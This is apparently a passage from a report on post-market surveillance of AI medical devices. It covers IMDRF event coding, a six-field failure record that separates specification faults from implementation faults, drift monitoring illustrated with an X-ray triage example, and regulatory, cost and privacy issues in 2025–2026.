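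IMDRF's coding rules at least make missing information visible. A manufacturer that knows only the name of the device can submit a fully coded first report by using codes such as "results pending completion of investigation". The final report must not contain these codes. This rule does little good if the manufacturer never submits a final report, and a final report can still give the cause as "cause not established".

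### What the international codes add

According to Emergo by UL, a consultancy, every IMDRF member except China and Russia has fully adopted the codes. FDA uses the same seven groups of codes for adverse event reports, though not for the causes of recalls. This is how IMDRF codes the missed pneumonia:

| Group of codes | Question it answers | Code for the missed pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device problem | What did people see go wrong? | False negative result |
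| Component | Which part was involved? | Computer software |
| Signs and symptoms | What condition did the patient develop? | Pneumonia |
| Health impact | What were the consequences? | Delay to diagnosis, and four others |
| Type of investigation | How did the manufacturer investigate? | Review of the event log; information from the hospital |
| Findings | What did it find? | AI training or validation problem |
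| Conclusion | What was the root cause? | Cause traced to the AI training or validation process |

The IMDRF codes separate the symptom from the cause, with different categories for software problems, wrong output and problems with how people use a device. A report can have several codes from each group, so it can record both a confusing screen and the user's misreading of it. The FDA's recall database would probably give such a case a single label, such as "software design".

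Conclusion codes still do not show whether the specification or the implementation was at fault. In the pneumonia example, the training data had too few elderly patients with other illnesses. If the firm never planned to include more of them, the specification was at fault. If its plan required them and the staff left them out by mistake, the implementation was at fault. Both cases would receive the same conclusion code.

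Codes for design faults overlap similarly. *Annex D 日本語訳*, a translation by Japan's device regulator (PMDA), has separate conclusion codes for a design that does not achieve its intended use, for missing or inadequate safety measures, and for inadequate software design. The morphine pump's missing daily limit could fit all three. IMDRF deliberately keeps its conclusion codes broad and considers it inappropriate to add one for every stage of design.

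An older international standard, ISO (2013), came closer to the two-link test. It had one code for problems with "the requirement for software to fulfil its function" and another for problems with the written program code. But its example of the first was a computer that locked up and could not save data, which sounds more like a coding error. Separate codes are not much use if the people assigning them do not know what the specification required.

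A new code, C1902, could help researchers find specification failures. It appears in release notes from IMDRF (2026), and the coding guide calls it "device problem excluded". In one of the guide's examples, a hospital complains that a patient monitor sounded no alarm when it lost a signal. The manufacturer finds nothing in the device's log to confirm this, concludes that the monitor is "operating per specifications", and uses the new code. The complaint may have been mistaken, or the specification may have required only a visual alarm, in which case the manufacturer's tests would not have shown whether that was safe. Researchers could start with reports that have this code and also describe an injury.

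### A minimal record

A later analyst could apply the two-link test to most failures with six pieces of information. Here they are for an invented case, in which a triage program fails to flag a collapsed lung:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Expected behaviour | Flag X-rays that show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. Detect at least 90% of cases. |
| Document that stated it | Software requirements specification, issue 4, item 12. It sets the 90% target for "adult chest X-rays" and names a test set, in which every patient was standing. |
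| Observed behaviour | The program gave the X-ray a score of 0.31, below its threshold of 0.50. A radiologist read it six hours later, and the patient needed emergency treatment. |
| Version | Program 3.2, model 14, threshold 0.50, installed on 3 March |
| Population | Intensive care patients lying down, with X-rays from a portable machine. The program detected 45 of the hospital's last 100 such cases, compared with 92 of 100 in standing patients. |
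| Nature of the fix | The firm added a target for portable X-rays to item 12, then retrained the model. It changed no other code. |

Suppose engineers rerun version 3.2 on the named test set and it detects 91% of cases. The program met its specification, so the failure was in the specification, which required too little because its writers had assumed that standing patients could represent all patients.

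The same case would be an implementation failure if two entries were different. Item 9 of the same document would require the program to convert images from portable machines so that bone appears white, and the firm would have fixed the fault by correcting a conversion routine that had left them inverted. The patient, the score and the delay would be unchanged.

The population field needs rates as well as a description, because a single missed case is compatible with a 90% target.

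The firm should cite the document that was in force when it released the version. Otherwise, it might rewrite the specification after an accident and judge the program against the new text. If no document covered the behaviour, the firm should enter "none", because that absence is useful information. Someone outside the firm should also be able to record a disagreement, since a manufacturer may prefer to blame the user.

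### Monitoring learned systems

Individual reports will often not reveal a gradual decline in a learned system's performance. Babic and colleagues distinguish two changes that can cause such a decline. In covariate shift, the mix of patients or images changes. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, for example because a new treatment makes a once-dangerous test result much less worrying.

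A firm can monitor a system's inputs, its outputs and what happens to patients. The first two are cheap because nobody has to establish the correct diagnosis. Suppose that the X-ray program's detection rates are 92% for standing patients and 45% for portable X-rays, and that the share of cases seen on portable X-rays rises from 10% to 40%. The program's overall sensitivity falls from

90% × 92% + 10% × 45% = 87%

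to

60% × 92% + 40% × 45% = 73%

Monitoring inputs would show more portable X-rays, and monitoring outputs might show fewer flags. But if their share had been 40% since installation, the sensitivity would always have been 73%, and neither measure would have changed. A wrong specification is usually wrong from the start, so monitoring that detects only changes can easily miss it.

If the firm compared the inputs with its training data instead of with last month's inputs, it would detect the portable X-rays but not a wrong label. The care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness could have had stable inputs and scores for years. Monitoring outcomes would also have missed the problem if the outcome had been cost. The firm has to measure the outcome it wants for patients, which may differ from what it trained the model to predict.

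Some outcomes take too long to observe. Nobody can fully check a five-year prediction of whether a cancer will return until five years have passed, and by then the firm has probably replaced the model. The firm could use an earlier sign, such as a suspicious scan after one year, but would then need evidence that the sign is a good substitute for the five-year outcome.

Treatment also changes outcomes. Suppose an alarm flags 100 hospital patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 10 who do deteriorate. Staff treat everyone the alarm flags and prevent 30 of the 50 deteriorations. The hospital's records then make the alarm look much worse than it is:

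| Measure | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | 50/60 = 83% | 20/30 = 67% |

If the firm retrained the model on these records, the model could learn to rate patients like the 30 whom staff saved as low risk. Conversely, if doctors stop treating patients who a program predicts will die, its predictions come true partly because doctors acted on them.

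Running the model silently avoids this, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model, but patients get no benefit in the meantime. A health system could instead introduce the alarm at its hospitals in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Once every hospital has it, the firm could rely on blind review of records by doctors, which would also help to check updates under a change control plan.

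### Rules and proposals in 2025 and 2026

EU law already requires manufacturers to report more than single events. *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices* explains that they must also report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if it could affect the balance of risks and benefits, and must define in advance what counts as significant. This rule could catch the rise in missed cases after a hospital buys more portable X-ray machines, if someone recognises the misses as incidents. If the program had always missed these cases, there would be no increase to report.

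The EU deadlines for reporting serious incidents are 2 days for a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 15 days for the rest. Great Britain brought in similar rules in June 2025, including a 15-day limit for most reports of serious incidents. Faster reporting helps warn other hospitals, but it also means more first reports will arrive before anyone knows the cause.

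Once the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to medical devices, firms will also have to collect and analyse data on how their AI systems perform throughout the systems' lifetimes. In the US, the FDA asked in September 2025 for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request imposed no new duties on firms.

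Regulators are also working on common guidance. In January 2026, a working group with chairs from the FDA and the UK regulator submitted a framework for managing AI devices from design to retirement, and IMDRF (2026) proposed 90 days of public comment on it. In August, IMDRF published a document on what predetermined change control plans should contain.

Babic and colleagues propose more specific duties. They suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a model's training data or conditions of use. They also suggest checking whether the model gives similar results for similar patients and how well it works for different groups. These checks could expose the poor results on portable X-rays even without such a change, as long as the firm thought to assess those patients as a separate group.

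Everhart and Stern propose that the FDA audit randomly chosen software devices and that insurance claims include device identifiers. The claims would then show how often people use each device and what happens to patients afterwards. Researchers could use those data to calculate rates of harm, but they would still need the six-part record to sort the harm by cause.

### Cost and privacy

All of this would cost money, and Ong and colleagues point out that regulators have limited staff and budgets, with competing demands on both, and that some have faced major cuts. The FDA receives several hundred thousand adverse event reports a year, so requiring the six-part record for each would be a heavy burden. It would be more practical to start with recalls, where the firm has usually had to find the fault anyway. There were about 150 software recalls a year from 2008 to 2012. Even if there are now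 several times as many, and each record takes two days to write, the records would cost little compared with the recalls themselves.

Monitoring outcomes can be much more expensive. Suppose that 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and the program detects 90% of them. The program then misses 10 cases in 10,000 X-rays, and finding them means checking nearly all the X-rays it did not flag. At a minute each, that takes more than 160 hours. With a triage program, a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray as part of normal care, so the hospital can compare the radiologist's report with the program's score. With a program that rules out disease so that nobody reads the scan, the hospital would have to pay for the extra reading. These programs also need checking most, because no radiologist will come across their mistakes later.

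The privacy objection is strongest for the population field. "A 73-year-old with a rare lung disease at a hospital with 40 beds" may identify a person even without a name. Regulators could keep the full record and publish only an age band, the type of ward and the type of machine. Ong and colleagues propose linking national databases so that regulators can share safety information without pooling the raw data. They also suggest publishing a minimum set of data for each approved device and marking where the regulator has withheld something. The same arrangement could protect manufacturers' trade secrets, since an analyst needs to know what the specification required of the device but rarely needs to see how the code achieves it.
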